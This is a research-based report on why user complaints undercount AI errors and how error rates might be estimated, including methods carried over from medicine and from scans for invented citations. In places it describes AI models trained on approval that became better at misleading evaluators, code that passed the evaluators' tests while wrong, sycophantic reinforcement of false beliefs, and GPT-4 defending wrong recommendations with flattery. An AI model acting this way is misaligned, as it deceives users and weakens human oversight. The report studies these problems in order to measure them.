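Researchers trained small models on two tasks and had people judge their output from before and after training. In the first task, a model answered questions about a long passage and defended its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, a model wrote short programs, and ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes to test each one. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not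 know which version of the model they were judging.

Collecting a human rating for every training example would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the questions, they used two AI models trained to imitate human judgements, one on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's choices between two chatbot answers on a public website. For the programs, they rewarded the model they were training for passing two simple tests, because human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests too.

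| Task | Training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Choices between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models had improved. Evaluators caught 53.3% of the errors made by the second model in the table before training and 29.8% after. If users reported a fixed share of the errors they noticed, complaints about that model would have fallen by 44%.

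Wen and colleagues also examined how the models misled people. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become lazier.

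The conditions made errors easy to miss. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), too long for most people to read in three minutes. The models were also tiny by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

The effect also depends on what training rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of human approval, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can make models harder to check even when nobody intends it, but it doesn't show that this happens to every trained model.

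Training a model to be friendly could distort complaint counts in the same way as sycophancy, if two findings hold for current products. According to a news story, *Friendly AI Chatbots More Likely to Support Conspiracy Theories, Study Finds*, Oxford University researchers found that chatbots adjusted to sound warmer were 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to support users' false beliefs. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more often with a warm chatbot's wrong answers.

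### From reports to an error rate

A measured noticing rate makes it possible to estimate the error rate from complaints. After someone removes the mistaken complaints, the calculation is:

wrong answers = valid reports ÷ (noticing rate × reporting rate)

Model A had 60 valid reports from 100,000 answers. If its users report 5% of the errors they notice, the estimate depends on the noticing rate as follows:

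| Noticing rate | Estimated wrong answers | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,000 | 12% |
| 20% | 6,000 | 6% |
| 40% | 3,000 | 3% |

A noticing rate of 10% to 40% is realistic for errors that aren't obvious. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants who were unsure resisted a consistently wrong assistant about 11% of the time. Nahar and colleagues' participants recognised 25% to 32% of minor errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught 30% to 35% of a model's wrong answers about passages after it had been trained. Across the 10% to 40% range, the estimated error rate varies fourfold, even if the reporting rate is known exactly.

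In practice, the reporting rate is uncertain too. If it is anywhere from 2.5% to 10%, the same 60 reports could mean an error rate as low as 1.5% or as high as 24%. Laboratory experiments are little help in estimating the reporting rate. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study had a dislike button beside every answer and little else to do, so they probably used the button much more than ordinary users would.

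The estimate is useful only if real users notice errors about as often as participants do. This is the main problem, and testing more people would not solve it. Suppose researchers plant 400 errors and participants catch 80 of them. The noticing rate is 20%, give or take about 4 percentage points, and the estimated error rate for Model A is between 5% and 7.5%, which is already fairly precise.

Comparing two models is easier because some of these mistakes cancel out. The true noticing rates in the earlier example were 20% for Model A and 10% for Model B. Suppose people in an experiment notice errors twice as often as real users, so researchers measure 40% and 20%. They would then estimate 3,000 errors for Model A and 4,000 for Model B. Both estimates are half the true number, but they correctly show that errors rose by a third, even though complaints fell by a third. This works only if the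 reporting rate stays the same and the experiment inflates the noticing rate by the same factor for both models.

The estimate also improves if researchers treat obvious and subtle errors separately. Suppose 40 of Model A's 60 valid reports concern obvious errors, which people notice 50% of the time, and 20 concern subtle ones, which they notice 25% of the time. If people report 5% of the errors they notice, the reports imply 1,600 errors of each kind, so obvious errors make up half of all errors even though they account for two-thirds of the reports.

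If users never notice a certain type of error, there will be no valid reports of it, whether the model makes ten such errors or ten thousand. No calculation based on user reports can therefore estimate how many there were.

### How realistic are planted errors?

The first difficulty is that participants have little at stake. A participant loses a few cents for getting a film question wrong, while a patient who follows bad medical advice could be seriously harmed. Marcoccia and colleagues found that even small stakes matter. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, small payments reduced the share of questions that people got wrong from about 92% to 79%. But people who were offered the same payments and had no AI got only 34% wrong, so the payments removed only a small part of the AI's effect. Larger stakes might remove more, though many real questions are trivial and give users even less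 reason to check.

Participants also differ from real users. Someone who takes part for pay or course credit may want to finish quickly, and is answering a researcher's question instead of their own. They can't discover an error by running a script or remembering the paper that the AI is summarising, so experiments may underestimate how often people catch errors in their own work. Yazan and colleagues also report that most people left their survey when they learned they had to install the browser extension. Those who stayed may use the web differently from those who left.

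Other features of the experiments could make people more alert than usual. Nahar and colleagues asked for an accuracy rating after every answer, and Wen and colleagues paid people to find errors. Most users have no such reminder. Errors were also very common, appearing in at least half of the answers in several experiments. A user who has read 50 good answers may read the next one less carefully than a participant who has just seen three bad ones.

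Planted errors may also be easier to notice than a model's own. Many people can recognise that the sun does not look pale violet from space, but fewer can tell when a real study's finding has been slightly exaggerated. The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues provides tentative evidence for this, since Gemini repaired more of the planted errors unaided than of the errors that real users had reported.

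Researchers can reduce this problem by using mistakes that models actually make. Marcoccia and colleagues used real wrong answers from Step 3.5 Flash, and Wen and colleagues had people judge whatever errors the models produced. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* also judged real responses from several models. Real errors are harder to work with, because someone first has to find them and establish the right answer, and researchers cannot control how many there are or how subtle they are.

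A company could get more realistic results by planting errors in its live product, but a user might act on a false drug dose before anyone corrected it. It would be safer to collect errors that experts have already found in real conversations and show them to volunteers who know about as much as the original users did. The volunteers would use each answer to complete a task, without being told to look for mistakes, and would learn afterwards which answers were wrong.

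## Does a user's silence mean the answer was right?

After most AI answers, the user either asks for something else or closes the window, and the developer never learns whether the answer was right. Anyone who estimates errors from conversation logs has to decide how to count these answers.

A user's silence can be read as satisfaction. Users have a reason to object to a bad answer, since the next one may be better, but they gain little by praising a good one. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) found this pattern in public chat logs, where only 9 of the 101 pieces of feedback identified by hand were positive. If people mostly speak up when something is wrong, their silence is some evidence that nothing is wrong.

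Silence can instead be treated as missing data. The teacher who thanked the system for the 27% would have been just as polite about a correct figure, so the teacher's reply doesn't show whether the figure was right. Missing data do little harm when they are missing by chance, but much more when the reason they are missing is connected with what the researcher wants to measure. Here the two are connected, because users are least likely to object to the errors that are hardest to see.

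A user's silence is stronger evidence that an answer was right when users report a larger share of errors. The table shows this for Model A, which gets 6,000 of 100,000 answers wrong and receives 94 complaints about correct answers.

| Share of errors that users report | Wrong answers with no complaint | Chance that an answer with no complaint is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,940 | 5.95% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 3.1% |
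| 90% | 600 | 0.6% |

The chance that an answer is wrong is 6% before anyone looks at the complaints. If users report 90% of errors, silence reduces that chance by about nine-tenths, so it is nearly correct to assume that silence means the answer was right. If they report only 1%, silence barely changes the chance of an error.

### How often users say anything

Users rarely click the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for Google's developers, rated about 0.6% of turns and left at least one rating in about 2% of conversations. But in *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 115 said they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down most times or every time they used it. Both findings may be right, because the products differ and someone who rates one answer per visit can leave dozens unrated.

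The main problem with user ratings is that users choose which answers to rate and can only report the errors they notice. The small number of ratings matters less. Reliable verdicts on a random 2% of 100,000 answers, or 2,000 answers, would be enough to estimate a 6% error rate to within about one percentage point.

Users object in words more often than they click a button. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 AI models. Of 223 conversations in which the user wrote more than once, 77 (35%) contained feedback. Much of it was ambiguous. Users repeated or rephrased the request in 37 cases and asked for clarification in 24. They told the model it was wrong in only 31 cases.

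Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback much more often in WildChat, where 30 of the 34 second messages they sampled contained feedback. Their definition included requests such as labeling an axis on a chart, which show that the user wanted something more but not that the first answer contained an error. The frequency of feedback therefore depends heavily on how it is defined. Still, *WildFeedback* (2024) found that when users express dissatisfaction, they are often complaining about the facts.

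These figures leave out conversations with only one exchange, in which the user never replied to the answer. About two-thirds of the million LMSYS chats and about a third of the Cider Chat conversations were this short.

Some users also appear silent because the software that searches the logs misses their feedback. The program that Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran on the full collection found 58 of the 101 pieces of feedback they had marked by hand, and 76 of the 134 items it flagged were false alarms. The best method that Liu and colleagues tried found only 36% of the feedback in a more thoroughly marked set. A large study that relies on such a program will count many users who complained as silent.

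Researchers can interpret silence more directly by finding the errors first and then checking how users responded. An earlier classification of user responses included "Ignore and Continue", for users who carry on despite an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left this category out because nobody had marked the errors in their conversations. They did find errors marked in a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, which contained 48 errors and 11 pieces of feedback. Even if each piece of feedback concerned a different error, users gave no feedback on at least 37 errors. The chatbot is far too old for these numbers to apply today, and users of the newer LMSYS models gave feedback more than twice as often.

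### Do silent users check the answer?

Silence would be more reassuring if users checked answers before accepting them. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measured how often they do so within the chat. Anthropic used a model, Claude Sonnet 4, to record whether users showed each of 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Most of the behaviours were ways of giving instructions, such as stating a goal or specifying a format, but three were ways of scrutinising the answers. Anthropic reported the results separately for conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

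| Behaviour | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questions the AI's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Identifies missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

In more than nine conversations out of ten, the user did not visibly check a fact. When Claude produced an artifact, users checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often (a relative drop of about 40%) and questioned its reasoning 3.1 points less often (about 19%). In conversations with artifacts, 64% of users clarified their goal, compared with 49% in the rest, so the drops do not simply reflect less involvement.

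One possible explanation is that work that looks finished discourages questions, which would fit the earlier evidence that people judge answers by their layout. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, and that users may check the work outside the conversation by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Running a program may reveal more of its faults than asking Claude whether it is correct, but the conversation would look the same as if nobody had checked.

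The figures probably overstate how often users scrutinise answers across all chats, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. It found none of the 11 behaviours in 200 of the chats it had screened out. Anthropic does not say what share of Claude conversations have only one exchange. If that share were two-thirds, as in the LMSYS collection, and none of those conversations contained a visible check, 2.9% of all conversations would include fact-checking, instead of 8.7%.

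Anthropic tested the index's reliability by comparing results across days and languages, but a classifier that consistently missed half of all checks would also give stable results. The 8.7% is also a share of conversations, most of which may contain no serious error, so it doesn't show how often users check a wrong answer.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) provides some evidence on what people do outside a chat. It tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Their 68,879 Google searches included 12,593 that produced an AI summary.

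| What users did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries may not be the only reason for these differences. Longer searches and questions were more likely to produce a summary, and people may behave differently after such searches regardless. The 1% is also approximate, because Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to find out which produced summaries, and counted clicks on only the first three sources in each. Some users may also have checked the answer by going straight to another website.

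Even so, 1% is very low, because readers have to open the source to discover overclaims like those Illingworth describes. If readers behaved like the people in Pew's sample, hardly any would notice the unsupported claims that Oumi found in AI Overviews. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment opened outside pages for about 62% of questions, so people may check much more in a laboratory than at home.

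According to a March 2026 paper cited by Axios, service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the mistakes.

### Asking users how it went

Researchers can also ask silent users what happened. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 college students a browser extension for reporting on their ChatGPT conversations. Over two weeks, the students submitted conversations with notes on what they had wanted and how it had gone, and satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed 194 conversations from 25 students. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that they had not achieved their goal.

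Students reported failure in 12% of conversations in which they sent a single message, and in 30% of those in which they followed up. In the single-message conversations, the student got an answer and left, so the transcript contains no objection. A developer who took that silence as satisfaction would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of these conversations.

The comparison also gives some support to the view that students who leave are satisfied. About 23% of all the conversations failed, and the reported failure rate was roughly half that when a student left after one answer. Part of the difference may be because easier requests needed only one message. But some follow-ups were clearly attempts to fix a bad answer, and students sent an average of 6.1 messages in failed conversations, compared with 3.1 in successful ones.

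This is a problem for developers who treat a long conversation as a good sign. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used conversation length as a signal of quality. Annotators preferred the resulting replies to the ordinary ones by 12 points, but the replies were also more often controversial or unfriendly. A long conversation may be a better sign when people are chatting for its own sake than when they want help with a task.

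Users may also leave because they have given up. One student stopped because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". A developer who saw only the transcript could easily mistake the end of that conversation for success.

The exact rates are unreliable. The 12% is about 9 failures in 75 conversations, so even if the sample were random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 21%. The students also chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, so routine questions with routine answers are probably underrepresented.

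The most common failure in this study was misunderstanding the request, which accounted for 15 of the 45. Only 7 failures involved factual errors or invented information. Students rated those conversations 3.57 on average, compared with 2.80 when the model had misunderstood them. Ojewale and colleagues think this is because some students only partly detected the errors. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and wrote that about 10% of the content was inaccurate.

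If a student did not notice an error, neither the note nor the rating would reflect it, and the researchers would count the conversation as a success. They therefore describe the 7 as a lower bound. Surveys like this one reveal problems that users noticed but did not report, which helps to estimate the reporting rate in the earlier formula, but not the noticing rate.

Students reported failure in 32% of coding conversations and about 12% of maths conversations. ChatGPT may have been worse at the coding tasks, but the gap may also reflect which errors students noticed, since code that doesn't run is much easier to notice than a mistake in a derivation.

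Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding a mode that automatically collects a random share of conversations. If users also said how those conversations went, a developer could compare their answers with the complaints in the logs and estimate the reporting rate for ordinary use.

### When users are pleased with a false belief

Some users respond to a falsehood with enthusiasm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. The usual mechanism was sycophantic agreement with something the user already suspected, and fabrication by the model was uncommon.

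In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The most informative comparison is between cases in which some harm seemed to have occurred:

- When users appeared to have adopted a false belief from the AI, they gave more thumbs-up than average.
- When users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, they gave far fewer. Many of these conversations contained expressions of regret.

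Ratings fell when users recognised the harm and rose when they did not. In one group of about 50 cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still believed the theories when the conversation ended, and some thanked Claude.

Sharma and colleagues found no cases in which the AI had demonstrably distorted a user's moral judgement, but they warn against concluding that there were none. They could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Users might regret a decision later and never tell Claude, or might not realise for years that anything had gone wrong.

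The ratings are limited evidence. Each one applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the false claim, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more accurate reply. Beliefs about persecution or a partner's hidden feelings also differ from a wrong date in a summary. But the result contradicts the idea that user satisfaction indicates accuracy, at least for this small class of conversations.

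The people who leave ratings can also change over time. The share of rated interactions with signs of these harms rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users or the users who leave ratings had changed. For example, if better models make fewer basic mistakes, users will leave fewer ratings about those mistakes, and other problems will make up a larger share of the remaining ratings.

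Written praise is no more reliable than silence as a sign that an answer was right. Liu and colleagues noticed that users of the public chat services often praised a model for complying with improper requests, including attempts to get around its safety rules.

### What an objection achieves

Users who object to an answer may fall silent again without getting a correct one. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied how GPT-4 responded when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned its work. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and found that GPT-4 defended its recommendations more forcefully as the consultants objected.

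The model typically began by adding statistics and other material to support its first conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be thorough, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of arguments and reassurance. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not supplying any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

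If a consultant eventually gave up, the log would contain a challenge, a long explanation and no further objection, and a developer could easily conclude that the explanation had resolved the matter. Walsh gives no figure for how often consultants accepted a wrong recommendation, so the study describes how GPT-4 argued without measuring how many errors went uncorrected as a result.

The sample and the task are also reasons for caution. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, so the 72 may be only those who tried to check GPT-4's output. Downes, a writer on education technology, points out that the model was OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of what the researchers call persuasion may have been a reasonable defence of a reasonable choice.

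Models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer. *Persuade AIs*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments with simple questions that GPT-4 could answer almost perfectly. Repeating a false claim was enough to mislead the older GPT-3.5, and persuasive arguments misled the models further. Both models are obsolete, so these results do not show how often the models of late 2026 give in. The earlier Gemini 3 Flash experiment used a newer model but began with wrong answers, so it does not show how often a model abandons a correct one either.

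Evidence from older chat logs is mixed on whether objecting helped. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare a chatbot's first reply with its reply after a complaint. The later reply scored higher 58% of the time when the model's input included the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it did not, perhaps because a reply to an objection often makes little sense as an answer to the original question.

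A model's response to an objection is poor evidence about who was right. If Model A gave in to all 154 complaints about its answers, it would abandon 94 correct answers, and a developer who counted its apologies as errors would record 154 wrong answers instead of 60. If it defended every answer, the 60 users who had caught a real error would hear more arguments for the wrong answer, and those who gave up would look as if they had been convinced. In either case, someone has to check the disputed claim against a source outside the conversation.

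## How many errors do reports miss when someone else counts too?

If users report only a small share of errors, the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that an output was correct. Complaints alone aren't enough to calculate that share. Someone has to search the same material for errors independently, then check how many of the errors they found were also reported. Medical researchers were making this comparison long before chatbots existed.

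### Hospital incident reports

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding injuries caused by medical care. The study used the records of 795 adults admitted to three US hospitals in October 2004.

The hospitals already had systems for staff to report incidents voluntarily. The researchers also ran software that screens the codes a hospital records when a patient leaves. Nurses and pharmacists then reviewed each patient's chart for clues that something had gone wrong, such as an abnormal lab result or the use of an antidote. They investigated each clue, and a doctor had to sign off on the review.

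| Method | Injuries found | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 354 | 90% |
| Discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
| Staff reports | 4 | 1% |
| All three | 393 | 100% |

Eight of the injuries were fatal, and staff reported none of them. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so neglect probably doesn't explain the missing reports.

The study's definition of injury probably widened the gap, because it included harm that nobody could have prevented, which staff may not have thought of as an incident. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the chart review method, partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute.

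Other studies found a smaller gap. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reports included about 4% as many injuries as this kind of chart review found. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* that reports captured 14% of harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

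The inspector general also asked hospital administrators why the other 86% of events went unreported. Staff did not see 61% of all events as something to report, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had not reported this time. So staff treated 39% of events as reportable and reported about 36% of those (14 ÷ 39). Even if they had reported the full 39%, they would still have missed 61% of events.

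These two shares only roughly correspond to the noticing rate and the reporting rate. A nurse may notice an injury but regard it as a normal complication, just as a chatbot user may notice a wrong date but think it too minor to mention.

A later report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that staff often did not record harm because their hospital defined it narrowly. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 events were absent from the hospitals' systems, and it was unclear whether another 16% had been captured. Hospitals had therefore captured between 35% and 51%. This range is not directly comparable with the earlier 14% because it also counts events that hospitals found through other surveillance, without a staff report.

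### Reactions to drugs

Doctors and other health workers can report suspected side effects to local or national reporting systems. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions (2006)* reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with a more intensive search. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

Those percentages imply very different totals, even though they look close together. If 82% of reactions go unreported, the true number is between five and six times the number reported, and if 98% do, it is 50 times.

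Serious reactions were not always more likely to be reported. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%.

### What carries over to AI

The same method applies directly to AI. Experts could audit real conversations for errors, and the developer could then check how many of those errors users had reported.

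The medical studies also suggest that people may not report an error even when it is serious or when they are trained to recognise it. Most chatbot users have less training than a nurse and no duty to report anything, but clicking a thumbs-down takes much less effort than filling in an incident form.

The reporting shares found in medical studies cannot be used to estimate AI errors. Model A's 60 valid reports would imply 6,000 wrong answers if users reported 1% of them, 1,000 if they reported 6%, and about 430 if they reported 14%. The estimate would therefore depend on which medical study was chosen. A second problem is that medical researchers counted injuries, many of which involve no error, whereas many AI errors harm nobody.

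Chart reviewers can also find an injury that the nurse on duty missed, because a chart contains lab results and notes by several people. A chat log usually contains only what the user and the model wrote, so a reviewer has to look elsewhere to find out whether a claim is true.

### Invented citations in court

Anyone can check whether an AI invented a citation, because the cited work either exists or does not. Researchers have counted invented citations both by collecting cases that somebody noticed and by scanning whole collections of papers.

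Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known database of court cases involving AI-invented material in legal filings. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A case normally enters the database only if a judge or an opponent notices the invented material, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. Charlotin says the database does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations.

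Rates cannot be calculated from the database because nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI, or how many of those had their citations checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, but those rates don't show how many errors reach the courts, because lawyers can remove errors before filing.

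Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That is a fair description of the cases courts have noticed, but it is much weaker evidence of how many invented citations they missed.

The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth, and largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. That may well be right, but the count would also fall if judges stopped mentioning invented citations in their decisions, or if AI systems began to misdescribe real cases instead of inventing them, since a misdescribed case is harder to notice than an invented one.

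A British collection has similar limits. Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 entries, including suspected and disputed ones. About 64% involve people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% involve lawyers. Lee, a barrister, warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group made and how closely courts checked them.

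### Scans of scholarly papers

A scan checks every reference it can, whether or not anyone complained, so errors can be counted as a share of the references checked. Maxim Topaz and colleagues published one of the largest scans in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that they took 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and checked 97.1 million of the papers' 125.6 million references against four databases. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers.

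The share of papers with invented references is growing quickly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took a different approach. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three archives of preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. They then estimated the number of invented references as follows:

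1. Software searched two large databases for the title of each reference and matched 95.1% of them.
2. An AI model removed references to things that were not academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The researchers looked up the rest on Google Scholar.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share from before AI writing tools became common, and treated the increase as invented references.

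They estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

| Source | Material searched | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Unknown number of court filings | 2,334 cases | None |
| Lee | Unknown number of UK filings | 100 entries | None |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 references | 1 in 24,000 references |
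| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references, 2020 to 2025 | 146,932 references (estimate for 2025) | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, depending on the archive, in August 2025 |

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations (2026)* cites both scans as evidence that the problem is widespread, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references were invented in August 2025. At an average of about 51 references per paper in their sample, that is roughly 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers. This is about 27 times the rate of 51.3 per 10,000 that Topaz and colleagues found in the last quarter of 2025.

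Topaz and colleagues probably missed many invented references, because they checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives to each paper it lists. An invented paper has no such number, so they could check a reference to one only if someone had attached a wrong number. They estimated how many of the references they flagged were really invented, but not how many invented references they failed to flag.

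The larger estimate could be too high because it assumes that the share of unmatched references would have stayed the same without AI. If authors began citing more works that the databases do not list, some of the increase would come from real references. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure conservative because they accepted small differences in spelling and looked only for titles that do not exist.

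In smaller scans, the final check can greatly change the count. *Testing Our Foundations (2026)* examined research on computing education and found 464 suspicious references. After checking them by hand, the researchers were confident that 30 were invented. Counting every suspicious reference would have given a total about 15 times as large, though their cautious check may have excluded some invented references.

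That scan found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. These increases are consistent with the fall in court cases, because most papers published in early 2026 would have been written in 2025.

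### How many had anyone caught?

The scans also allow a comparison like the one in hospitals. Topaz and colleagues found invented references in 2,810 papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. They had acted on about 45. Publishers may have known about some of the rest but not yet acted, particularly as many of the papers were recent.

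Zhao and colleagues measured how many invented references got through two earlier stages of screening. An estimated 78.8% got past the moderators who screen submissions to the preprint archive arXiv. The moderators don't set out to check references, and they may have rejected many of the papers containing the rest for other reasons. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review.

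These miss rates are high for an error that a title search can reveal. Zhao and colleagues believe that citing real references for claims they do not support is a more common error and harder to detect. Reviewers probably miss an even larger share of these errors.

### Estimating what both searches missed

Every comparison so far treats the more thorough search as if it found nearly everything. When it doesn't, the overlap between the two searches can help estimate how many errors both missed. Petersen devised this method, called capture–recapture, in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*).

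To count fish, a biologist catches some, marks them and lets them go. If 40% of a later catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 40% of all the fish. The same reasoning works for errors. One checker might find 60 errors in a set of answers, and another, working separately, might find 50, including 20 that the first also found.

The first checker found 20 of the second checker's 50 errors, or 40%. If that is the first checker's success rate for errors in general, then 60 is 40% of the total, and the total is 150:

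total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

| | Second checker found | Second checker missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker found | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| First checker missed | 30 | 60 (estimated) | 90 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Between them the checkers found 90 different errors, so the estimate is that both missed 60.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 300 with 10 errors in common and 100 with 30. Even if the checkers do have 20 in common, the true total could be anywhere from about 110 to 200 because of chance alone.

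False alarms also distort the estimate. If 10 of the claims each checker flagged were actually correct, and none of those were among the 20 that both flagged, the right calculation would be 50 × 40 ÷ 20, which gives 100 errors instead of 150.

### When both searches miss the same errors

*Inferring the size of the causal universe (2018)* explains that the simplest version of the method assumes every item is equally likely to be caught. Errors in AI answers don't meet this assumption, because both checkers tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones.

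Suppose the answers really contain 500 errors, 100 obvious and 400 subtle. The first checker finds 50% of the obvious errors and the second finds 40%. Each finds only 2.5% of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| First checker finds | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Second checker finds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both find (on average) | 20 | 0.25 | About 20 |

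The checkers again report 60 and 50 errors, with 20 in common, and the formula again gives 150, but the true total is 500. The overlap consists almost entirely of obvious errors, which makes both checkers look much better at finding errors than they are.

Estimating the two kinds separately helps a little. The formula gives the correct total of 100 for the obvious errors. For the subtle ones, the checkers will usually find no errors in common, so the formula gives no answer, but they learn that they cannot estimate that part of the total.

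The bias disappears if just one of the searches is equally likely to find every error. For example, if experts checked a random sample and were as likely to find a subtle error as an obvious one, the estimate would be sound even if users noticed only obvious errors. In practice, experts also miss more of the subtle errors, so the estimate is usually best read as a minimum.

If the second checker skips answers that the first has already flagged, the overlap will instead be too small and the estimate too high.

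This method can't be used on the two scans of PubMed Central because Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without deciding which individual references were invented, so there is no list to compare. Both scans also used Google Scholar, which increasingly lists papers that do not exist because other papers have cited them. Both may therefore miss an invented reference that has spread in this way.

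### From software to AI

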